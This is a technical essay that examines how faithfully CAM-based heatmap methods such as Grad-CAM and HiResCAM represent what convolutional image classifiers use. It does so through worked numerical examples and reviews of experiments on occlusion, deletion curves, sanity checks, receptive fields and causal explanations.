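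A cell can also be replaced with something other than zero, such as the average cell of the same image, which in the example contains the numbers 2 and 1. Replacing the top-left cell then lowers the score by 1.75 instead of 3, and replacing the top-right cell raises it by 1.75 instead of 0.5. Using the same replacement for every cell shifts all the effects by the same amount, so the cells' ranking stays the same, but a cell with a small positive value can lower the score relative to the average cell. The choice of replacement can matter more when deleting pixels. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) ranked several types of network by how faithful their heatmaps were, and the order reversed when they blurred the highlighted pixels instead of setting them to zero.

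### What the cut at zero hides

The proof applies to values before the cut. In the two-filter network, the cut turns the two values of −0.5 into zeros. A reader of the finished map would therefore expect deleting the top-right cell to have no effect, but deleting it raises the score. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) argues more generally that a negative or minimal CAM value "has little connection to the insensitivity of the model" at that location. A blank cell may contain no activity, activity that lowers the class score, or activity in several filters whose effects cancel.

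The cut also hides whether the positive effects outweigh the negative ones. If the two cold cells had effects of −3.5 each instead of −0.5, the score would be 3 + 3 − 3.5 − 3.5 = −1, but the finished map would be the same.

Setting negative values to zero does help to locate objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out this step in a comparison on ImageNet, the localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But a negative cell need not belong to another object. Its sign means only that the class would score higher without it. For readers interested in effects, a map with one colour for each sign would keep both the positive and the negative values.

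### When the head weights positions differently

In VGG-16, each unit in the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position in every feature map, so activity in the top-left corner can raise a class's score while the same activity in the bottom-right corner has no effect on it.

The simplest such head is a single linear layer with one weight per position. Take filter 1 of the example on its own, with the feature map and position weights

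$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is 4 × 1 = 4, and all of it comes from the top-left cell. The gradients are the position weights themselves. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that, while HiResCAM multiplies position by position:

$$\text{Grad-CAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{HiResCAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

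Deleting the top-left cell lowers the score from 4 to 0. Deleting the bottom-right cell does not change it, because that cell's weight is zero, but Grad-CAM marks the two cells as equally important. HiResCAM gives both effects correctly, as it does for any head made of a single linear layer, because deleting a cell removes exactly the products that HiResCAM adds up for that cell.

Averaging can also make Grad-CAM highlight a cell that lowers the score or miss cells that affect it. If the position weights change to 3 in the top-left corner, −1 in the bottom-right and 0 elsewhere, their average is still 0.5 and the map stays the same, but deleting the bottom-right cell now raises the score by 4. If the weights in those corners are instead 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the map is blank, even though deleting either cell changes the score by 4.

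*Score-CAM* (2019) states that Grad-CAM reduces to CAM if only one fully connected layer follows the chosen layer. That condition is not enough, because the example meets it and Grad-CAM still does not reduce to CAM. The feature maps must also pass through average pooling before the fully connected layer.

Draelos and Carin removed the average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, ended each with one fully connected layer, and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines for 20 kinds of object. They then measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. Grad-CAM's mean distance was above zero for every class, ranging from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's was zero for every class by definition, because its formula is the same as the formula for the locations used when a network ends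 in this way. The experiment shows that training leaves the position weights uneven enough for the two methods to differ.

On the same photographs, Grad-CAM was slightly better at finding objects. For the ResNet variant, the overlap between a Grad-CAM map and the object averaged 31.8% of the area the two covered together, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, who for most classes judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM's focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM's.

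So the less accurate account of the network's computation looked more convincing. Draelos and Carin argue that explanations should never be judged by their overlap with the object, because a network may recognise trains by their tracks, in which case a correct heatmap highlights the tracks. They also give examples from chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM falsely suggests that the network relied on the wrong organ.

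### Several nonlinear layers

VGG-16's head has three fully connected layers with ReLU between them, and HiResCAM also loses its guarantee there. Draelos and Carin acknowledge this, and for sensitive uses they recommend only networks that end in a single fully connected layer.

Each ReLU unit in the head is either on or off. As long as the same units stay on, the head is a weighted sum plus a constant, and a cell's HiResCAM value is the exact effect of deleting that cell. If the deletion switches units on or off, the head becomes a different weighted sum, and the gradient at the original image contains no information about it. Deleting one weakly active cell out of 196 may switch few units or none, but deleting the most active cell, usually the one of most interest, is more likely to switch some.

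Two ReLU units are enough to make HiResCAM wrong. Let the score depend on a single number x as

$$S = \max(0,\, x - 3) + \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

and let x be 4. The score is 1, the gradient is 1 and the HiResCAM value is 4. Setting x to 0 turns off one unit and turns on the other, and the score is still 1. HiResCAM makes the opposite error with the previous section's head 10 · min(x, 1), where it leaves x blank.

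If the head doesn't connect a cell to the class score, HiResCAM still guarantees a value of zero there, because the gradient is zero. Grad-CAM doesn't guarantee this, because it averages in gradients from other cells. Hamilton and colleagues describe this as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires that a player who never changes the payoff receive nothing. They demonstrate it with an image-comparison system whose formula discards the left half of one picture's feature maps, where Grad-CAM still highlights things on the left.

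Their fix is to integrate gradients. The method scales all the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps, averages each cell's gradients over the steps, and multiplies the average by the activations. For 10 · min(x, 1) at x = 4, the gradient is 10 for the first quarter of the steps and 0 afterwards, which gives 10 × ¼ × 4 = 10, the right answer. The method also gives 10 for 10 · max(0, x − 3), where the gradient times the activation had given 40.

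Even so, integrated gradients measure contributions rather than effects. They assign 5 to each input in the previous section's example, where either input suffices for the full score, as the Shapley value does. To reduce the errors that nonlinear layers cause, *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) also averages gradients along a path, but its path runs from a baseline image to the actual one. It still gives each feature map a single weight, so it does not solve the problem with positions.

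For a head like VGG-16's, a researcher can measure the effect of deleting a cell by deleting it and rerunning the head. A 14×14 grid takes 196 runs of the head, and the convolutional layers run only once.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) demonstrates the position problem with a theorem and an experiment. Both use networks in which part of the image has no path to the output, so any heat there must be wrong.

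The theorem is about an untrained network. A greyscale image passes through one convolutional layer with V filters, then ReLU and max pooling, and a single linear layer with a weight for every position produces the score. The weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. All the others, and the filters, are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position satisfies

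$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert m \rVert_2 .$$

Here the feature maps measure h × w before pooling and h′ × w′ after it, and m is the patch of the image that the filters cover at that position. The last factor, the norm of m, is the square root of the sum of the patch's squared pixel values, so it is above zero unless the patch is completely black. Grad-CAM is therefore expected to show some heat wherever the image is not black, including the half that the network cannot use.

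The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so before the cut at zero the expected value is 0 at every position. The cut alone makes it positive, by keeping the positive outcomes and discarding the negative ones, so the positive expectation is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it sounds. The more important problem is that the bound has no term for whether the head uses the position. Two patches with the same norm, one in the visible half and one in the blind half, have exactly the same distribution of Grad-CAM values.

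Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only networks before training, though they cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights. They defend their choice of a single linear layer by saying that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But in a ResNet that layer follows average pooling, which gives every position the same weight, so a ResNet cannot have this kind of blind zone.

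The experiment used a modified VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. It had no final pooling step, so the full 14×14 grid reached the first fully connected layer, where the weights for the bottom nine rows were fixed at zero. Each cell in the five remaining rows draws on a large patch of the photograph, so information from well below the fifth row still affects the output. Only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, have no influence on it.

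With the mask, the network still ranked the right class first for 66.5% of validation images and among its top five for 87.0%, against 71.5% and 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to the fact that ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 test images, each set with one image for each of 100 animal classes. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The seam is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the images so that one animal lay mostly in the blind zone.

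Their measure of misplaced heat is a ratio of norms. For a heatmap Λ, enlarged to 224×224 pixels, it is

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{bottom 54 rows}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2},$$

which they multiply by 100. A value of 22.7 does not mean that 22.7% of the heat lies in the blind zone. Squaring the ratio gives the zone's share of the sum of squared values, which in this case is about 5%. A uniform map, with the same heat everywhere, would get 100 × √(54/224), or about 49.

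The table gives the average for each method, along with how the method weights the feature maps.

| Method | Weight for each feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with active positions counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, rescaled by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
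| Score-CAM | Score when the feature map serves as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in score when the feature map is zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights whose combined map, as a mask on the image, gives the highest score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern of variation across the feature maps, regardless of class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

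Every method except HiResCAM put heat in the nine masked rows, which could not have affected the output. Grad-CAM put far less there than a uniform map would, though the amount varied widely between images. EigenCAM, which does not use the head, put slightly more there than a uniform map would. HiResCAM's formula guarantees zero heat in these rows because the gradient there is zero.

HiResCAM errs in the other direction, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out. Once enlarged, its map is blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% cannot affect the score. The blank area correctly marks cells that the head does not use, but it wrongly excludes the pixels between the 24% and 61% boundaries, which can still influence the score through cells higher up.

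One network is enough to refute the general claim that a highlighted cell must have affected the score, but the experiment does not show how often Grad-CAM is misleading on ordinary networks. An unmodified VGG-16 has uneven position weights but no solid block of zeros, and the test images deliberately put a recognisable animal where the tested network could not use it.

### Why the variants do not help

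Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM had poor results even though both replace gradients with real interventions. Ablation-CAM sets an entire feature map to zero and measures how far the score falls. In the position-weight example, the score falls from 4 to 0, so the filter gets a weight of 1 and the Ablation-CAM map is the feature map itself, with a 4 in the top-left corner and another in the bottom-right. The method correctly measures the effect of removing the whole filter, but then spreads that effect over every cell where the filter is active.

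With the simple head, these variants can even give up the exactness that CAM has. Removing filter 1 from the two-filter network lowers the score from 5 to −1, and removing filter 2 raises it to 6. Ablation-CAM divides these changes by the original score, which gives weights of 1.2 and −0.2 and the map

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4.8 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 4.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The true effects, 3 and −0.5, differ in size by a factor of six, but the values in this map differ by a factor of twelve because the method counts a filter's activity twice, once in the weight and again in the map.

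Score-CAM uses softmax to turn its scores into weights, so every weight is positive. Feature maps after ReLU contain no negative numbers, so no heatmap cell can be negative either. Score-CAM would give the top-right cell a positive value, even though deleting that cell raises the score. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) uses only positive gradients, which also leaves out evidence against the class. It was designed to locate objects better, especially several of the same kind in one picture, and a method can do that while its heatmap values move further from the effects of deletion.

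### What the sanity checks can detect

Defenders of Grad-CAM can cite a well-known test that it passes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant to explain a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down to the first, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct ones.

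Grad-CAM's maps and plain gradients with respect to the pixels changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced nearly the same picture no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM map, did too. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a photograph without using a network.

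Grad-CAM passed more clearly on some measures than on others. On one index of structural similarity, its maps for the ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

A map that passes this test depends on the learned weights, so it is not merely a processed copy of the photograph. But the test only compares maps with each other, not with the effect of a deletion, so a map that passes can still misrepresent what the weights do.

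The position-weight example makes the gap concrete. Exchange the two rows of weights, so that the bottom row has the ones and the top row the zeros:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is still 4, but now all of it comes from the bottom-right cell. The average weight is still 0.5, so the Grad-CAM map does not change. Adebayo and colleagues use the term "invariance" for a change to the network that leaves a method's output the same, and they advise rejecting a method if one of its invariances is incompatible with the task. Grad-CAM is invariant to moving a filter's weights between positions, and this disqualifies it as a way to find out which cells mattered.

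Randomising all the weights does not expose this flaw, because random weights also have different averages. The ImageNet experiment could not have exposed it either, because its network, Inception v3, has average pooling and one linear layer, so it has no position weights to move.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the test itself. If an image contains only a white handwritten digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit. Their saliency maps could then be similar and both correct, so the similarity would not count against the method that made them.

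They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison, and those images also affect the maps. In a causal graph, this creates a second path between the choice of network and the map, running back through the task. Their remedy is to hold the task fixed and include tasks for which a trained network should rely on something that a random one would not single out.

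In one such task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from the first group. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and its maps for the trained networks highlighted the relevant object.

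This is a good reason not to treat failure of the original test as proof that a method is useless. It gives less support for using Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs. If its maps of photographs look the same whatever the weights are, a user cannot learn from them what the network has learned, even if the maps happen to be right.

Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM. Their more relevant conclusion for a method that already passes is that the condition may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their own tasks are more demanding because they come with an expected answer. If a network identifies the shape, its map should lie on the shape. But this assumes that the network uses the shape, which is inferred from its high accuracy. The masked VGG-16 requires no such inference, because its zero weights guarantee that the bottom of the picture had no effect.

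## From a cell of the last layer to a region of the image

In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the value of a heatmap cell gives the exact effect of deleting that cell. It does not establish that the pixels under a red area of the heatmap raised the score, although people who look at the heatmap usually conclude that they did.

For example, suppose an image is a strip of four patches with brightness 0, 0, 6 and 0. The last layer has one filter, which covers a patch and its two neighbours, with a weight of 1 for the right-hand neighbour and 0 for the other two patches. Each cell then contains the brightness of the patch to its right, so the cells are 0, 6, 0 and 0. The class score is their mean, 1.5. The heatmap is red over the second patch. Setting the second cell to 0 lowers the score to 0, as the heatmap suggests, but painting the second patch black changes nothing,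 because it was already black. The score comes entirely from the third patch, where the heatmap is blank.

If the filter instead gives all three patches a weight of 1, the cells are 0, 6, 6 and 6 and the score is 4.5. Deleting any one warm cell lowers the score by 1.5, while painting the third patch black lowers it by 4.5. Two of the three warm cells lie over black patches.

Deleting a cell can have a different effect from painting over the image patch beneath it, even if the filter responds only to that patch. Deleting the cell sets its numbers to zero, while painting over the patch makes the convolutional layers compute new numbers from the paint. Those numbers may not be zero, since a grey square has edges and corners to which some filters may respond.

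### How much of the photograph affects one cell

The theoretical receptive field of a cell is the region of the image that can affect it at all. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width in pixels for a network with L layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_l$ is its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. Each layer widens the receptive field by $k_l - 1$ times the product of the strides of all earlier layers.

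For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide, although the heatmap draws each cell over a patch only 16 pixels wide. This explains the long reach of the unmasked cells in the blind-zone experiment. After one more pooling step, the field is 212 pixels wide. For ResNet-50, Araujo and colleagues give 483 pixels. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, ResNet-50's last layer is a 7×7 grid, and by their figures the field of every cell, even in the corners, contains the whole photograph, so in principle any pixel can affect any cell.

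In practice the pixels in a field do not have equal influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible impact on the unit, and they measure impact by the gradient of the unit with respect to each pixel. Central pixels have more impact because they reach the unit by more paths. With three layers of filters that are three pixels wide, the numbers of paths from seven neighbouring pixels to one unit are

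$$1,\ 3,\ 6,\ 7,\ 6,\ 3,\ 1.$$

With more layers, this profile approaches a bell curve. For n such layers with equal weights, its standard deviation is √(2n/3) pixels, while the theoretical field is 2n + 1 pixels wide. Going from 10 layers to 40 therefore widens the theoretical field from 21 pixels to 81 but raises the standard deviation only from 2.6 to 5.2.

Luo and colleagues also trained a ResNet to label the parts of street scenes. Its top layer had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 after, when it covered roughly 7% of the theoretical area. This helps the case for heatmaps, because a cell mostly reflects what is near it. But the grid has one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, so the effective field was still about nine times as wide as the patch a heatmap would assign to the cell. The measurement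 also uses gradients, so it describes responses to tiny changes, and a pixel well away from the centre could still matter a great deal in a particular photograph.

### What enlarging the grid assumes

Software usually enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. In the two-filter network, the top row of the CAM map had the values 12 and −2. A pixel halfway between the two cell centres gets 5, although no cell had that value and nobody tested the pixel. The smooth slopes of a heatmap come from this averaging and add no information about the network.

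Enlarging the heatmap also assumes that each cell corresponds to the patch at the same relative position in the photograph. The centres of the receptive fields match the centres of those patches in VGG-16 but not in ResNet-50. According to figures from Araujo and colleagues, the receptive field of ResNet-50's top-left cell is centred on pixel 2, counting from zero, whereas the patch beneath that cell runs from pixel 0 to pixel 31 and is centred at 15.5. The whole heatmap therefore sits about 14 pixels too far down and to the right. This offset hardly matters for a dog that fills the frame, but it could matter for a small lesion on a scan.

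Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, state the usual assumption that each cell of their 14×14 map "corresponds to" a 16×16 patch of the image. They conclude that the map can identify the region that matters but cannot resolve the edges of single fingers. This treats the problem as one of resolution, but each cell also depends on parts of the image outside its patch, which is a more serious problem.

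### Covering parts of the image

Researchers can test directly whether a patch matters by changing it and running the whole network again. In occlusion, they cover one part of the image with a small square, usually of a single colour, record how far the class score falls, then move the square and repeat. The drops form an occlusion map, in which each value is the measured effect of an intervention on pixels.

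Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM is faithful, using occlusion maps as the reference. On 2,510 images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's map and the occlusion map. A rank correlation is 1 if all locations have the same order in both maps and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Method | Average rank correlation with occlusion |
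|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP, which traces a class back through the network as probabilities | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than earlier methods. The ranking of the methods supports this, but the correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.254 means that one map's ranks account for about 6% of the variation in the other's. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, the two maps agree on which of two locations matters more in about 59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Guided Backpropagation, which gives nearly the same picture when most of a network's weights are random, has a correlation two thirds as high as Grad-CAM's.

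The occlusion map is an imperfect reference too, so the low figure does not show that Grad-CAM is at fault. The occlusion map depends on the size and colour of the square, and it misses any region that has a substitute elsewhere in the picture, such as a second dog.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed a test in 2018 that removes pixels cumulatively. For the deletion curve, the researcher starts with the full image, replaces pixels in order from the highest heatmap value to the lowest, and plots the class probability until no original pixels are left. If the heatmap highlights what the network relies on, the probability should fall early and the area under the curve should be small. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap should produce a large area.

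Ahmed and Syfullah used deletion and insertion curves to check a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. On 200 test images, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.081 and an insertion area of 0.888, compared with 0.211 and 0.605 for pixels in random order. Grad-CAM++ was between the two on both tests, with 0.110 and 0.774. They say this confirms that the highlighted region "is the evidence the network relies on".

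However, the two random scores should be about equal if both tests use the same replacement, because removing pixels at random and restoring them at random both leave a random scatter of original pixels among replaced ones. The scores differ by 0.394, more than Grad-CAM differs from random order on either test. The most likely explanation is that the deletion test used a different replacement, although Ahmed and Syfullah describe a blurred baseline for both. If so, the choice of replacement affected the result more than the choice between Grad-CAM and random order.

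Random order is also a weak baseline. It removes isolated pixels from all over the image, whereas following the heatmap removes a connected region, often in the middle, where photographers put their subject. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) makes a related criticism of papers that show a few maps as illustration, because readers cannot tell an informative map from one that merely favours certain positions. A fairer control would remove a region of the same size from the centre, or use the heatmap of a different photograph.

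Another measurement by Ahmed and Syfullah limits what the highlighted region can explain. When they multiplied each image by its Grad-CAM map, so that only the highlighted parts stayed bright, the network's confidence fell by 54% on average. With Grad-CAM++, whose maps are tighter, it fell by 97%. They infer that the network uses context around the fingers that the tighter maps leave out. The drop could also occur because the network performs poorly on photographs that fade to black.

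### Did the region matter, or did the mask?

The main objection to all these tests is that the score may fall because of the added grey rectangle, not because of the loss of what it covers. Classifiers learn from ordinary photographs, not from photographs with grey rectangles placed over them. Suppose a network's score is three times the strength of "hair" minus two times the strength of "sharp straight edge". Covering a piece of blank wall then lowers the score because the rectangle adds sharp edges, even though the wall contributed nothing to the score.

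The measured effect is real despite the objection. The network returns a score for any grid of pixels, so painting these pixels grey has a well-defined effect, which the experiment measures exactly. The doubtful step is to infer from a lower score with grey paint that the score would also have been lower without the hair. Researchers have tried to make this inference more reliable by choosing a better replacement for the pixels.

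The simplest option is a less conspicuous colour. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) fills the gap with the median pixel value of the training set, arguing that zeros produce artefacts. The patch is still flat and has edges. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) instead uses a heavily blurred copy of the image, replacing 1.8% of the pixels at a time, and argues that the results stay closer to real images. A blur has softer borders, but it keeps colours and rough shapes. If the network recognises a lawn by its green, blurring the lawn removes almost none of that information, and the test will wrongly suggest that the lawn did not matter. Switching from black to blur also reversed Jia, Zhao and Li's ranking of networks.

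Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hole with something plausible. The result looks like a photograph, which answers the objection as well as any edit can. But the generative model may paint the hair back in, or add a hat that has its own effect, so the measured effect now also depends on what that model generates. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* describes another option for edited images, which is to restore the original pixels. This is probably the cleanest replacement, but it requires an original, and no one has a second version of a nurse's photograph that differs only in the hair.

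Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to address this objection by retraining. They remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on masked images, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain a drop. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since it requires a new network for every saliency method and every amount of removal. It also no longer tests the network that produced the heatmaps. If the old network relied on hair and the new one learns to use uniforms instead, accuracy may hardly fall, even though the heatmaps correctly showed what the old network used. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, as when a bird-shaped hole suggests that the image contained a bird. Retraining is better suited to measuring how much information about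 the class the removed pixels held across the whole dataset than to explaining why one network gave one answer.

None of these replacements is neutral, so a claim about a region's effect is complete only if it specifies the replacement used. A sensible precaution that takes little extra work is to apply the same mask to a part of the image that should not matter and compare the two drops in the class score.

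### Testing what people read into a heatmap

In a video game, an experimenter can change the image without a mask by changing the state of the game and rendering the new screen. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* with Atari-playing agents, which are networks that receive the screen as an image and choose the next move.

They first collected 46 claims that other researchers had made from saliency maps of such agents, in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took a highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

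To make such readings testable, Atrey and colleagues rewrite them in a fixed form: a certain thing on the screen is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then change the thing in the game and check whether salience and behaviour change as the hypothesis predicts. They tested three hypotheses in this way:

- **Breakout, tunnels.** In this game a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The gap was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the experimenters moved the bricks sideways, the salience did not move with the gap. It grew weaker or stronger depending on where the gap was.
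- **Amidar, the score.** The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so perhaps the agent used it as a guide to its route. The experimenters reset the score now and then, randomised it, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse, to varying degrees, but the salience of the score stayed close to its original course. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant.
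- **Amidar, enemies.** Nearby enemies seemed more salient, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the relation between distance and salience was weak and inconsistent across the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies themselves, even the clearest of these correlations (−0.275) shrank to almost nothing (−0.028).

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool. A map can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm it alone. That conclusion fits the results for the tunnel and the enemies well. The result for the score in Amidar is more mixed. Altering the score did change how the agent played, so the map correctly marked the score as important, but it did not reliably show how the score affected play.

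Their maps showed gradients with respect to pixels, the effects of blurring small regions, or the effects of masking whole objects. None was a CAM or Grad-CAM map, so the experiments do not measure how accurate Grad-CAM is. They are relevant to the next step, which is to infer from a highlighted region what the network has supposedly learned. That inference was unsafe even for the two kinds of map that came from interventions on pixels. Grad-CAM does not intervene on pixels and has no evident advantage here.

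### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, for example when someone uses them to identify spurious features. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if its values for the sum of two models are the sums of its values for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

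The three heads in the earlier table of gradients and effects illustrate why. With x = 0 as the baseline, a complete method must assign x the value 10 for all three, although their gradients at x = 4 are 2.5, 0 and 10. Completeness constrains only the total change between the baseline and the image, which determines almost nothing about how the output behaves near the image.

The theorem does not apply to CAM, whether CAM is taken to explain the class score by the cells of the last layer or by the pixels. For the cells, CAM with its simple head is both complete and linear, but the models it explains are weighted sums, which are not a rich enough class. For the pixels, the networks are a rich enough class, but CAM is not complete in the required sense. The average of its map equals the class score, apart from the bias, rather than the difference between that score and the score of a baseline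 image. These can differ because even a black image may activate some filters.

Finished Grad-CAM maps fail both conditions because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. In the two-filter network, the cells of the finished map add up to 6, but the score is 5. The maps also fail linearity, because a score plus its negative is zero, which has a blank map, but the finished maps for the score and its negative contain no negative values and so cannot cancel.

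So the theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, but a method can fail to meet the theorem's conditions and still be uninformative. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being equally good models that rank the features differently, so the result matters less for a heatmap that has to be faithful to a single trained network than for one ranking meant to cover a whole family of networks.

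Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating precisely what one wants to know about the model, then running the model repeatedly to find out. They report that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods.

### Searching for a sufficient region

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the network to give the same answer when every other pixel is set to a fixed masking colour. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. An explanation of this kind identifies a region that would be enough by itself, rather than measuring how much each region contributes.

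They derive this definition from Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causes, which also lets them call a single pixel a cause. A pixel is a cause if there is some set of other pixels such that masking all or part of the set leaves the network's answer unchanged, but masking the whole set and this pixel together changes it. If the smallest such set has k pixels, the pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Suppose either of two bright pixels is enough for the answer. Masking one changes nothing, but masking both changes the answer, so k is 1 and each pixel has a responsibility of 1/2. Occlusion, which covers one pixel at a time, would find no effect for either.

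Finding the exact answer is computationally hopeless for a real photograph, so their program, ReX, approximates it:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network with different combinations of them masked.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility and subdivides those that matter, until the pieces are smaller than ten pixels or a similar limit applies.
3. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results into a map.
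4. It adds pixels to a masked image, highest responsibility first, until the network gives its original answer.

The final set is always sufficient, but it may not be quite minimal.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by applying the last step to every method's map and measuring how much of the image it needed. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, ReX needed 3.3% of the image on average and Grad-CAM 4.9%. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 2.9% and 3.4%. When they added a black patch that did not change the network's answer, 97% of ReX's explanation for ResNet-50 lay outside the patch, compared with 85% of Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM did better on one collection of photographs with outlined objects, where 67% of its explanation fell inside the object, compared with 62% of ReX's.

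ReX searches for small sufficient sets, so it should do well on a measure that rewards them. It may be more surprising that, for these two networks, Grad-CAM's ranking of pixels leads to a sufficient region almost as small as the one a dedicated search finds, and the map takes almost no time to compute. Although Grad-CAM's maps correlate weakly with occlusion maps, the method is fairly good at locating a part of the photograph that would be enough for the network's answer.

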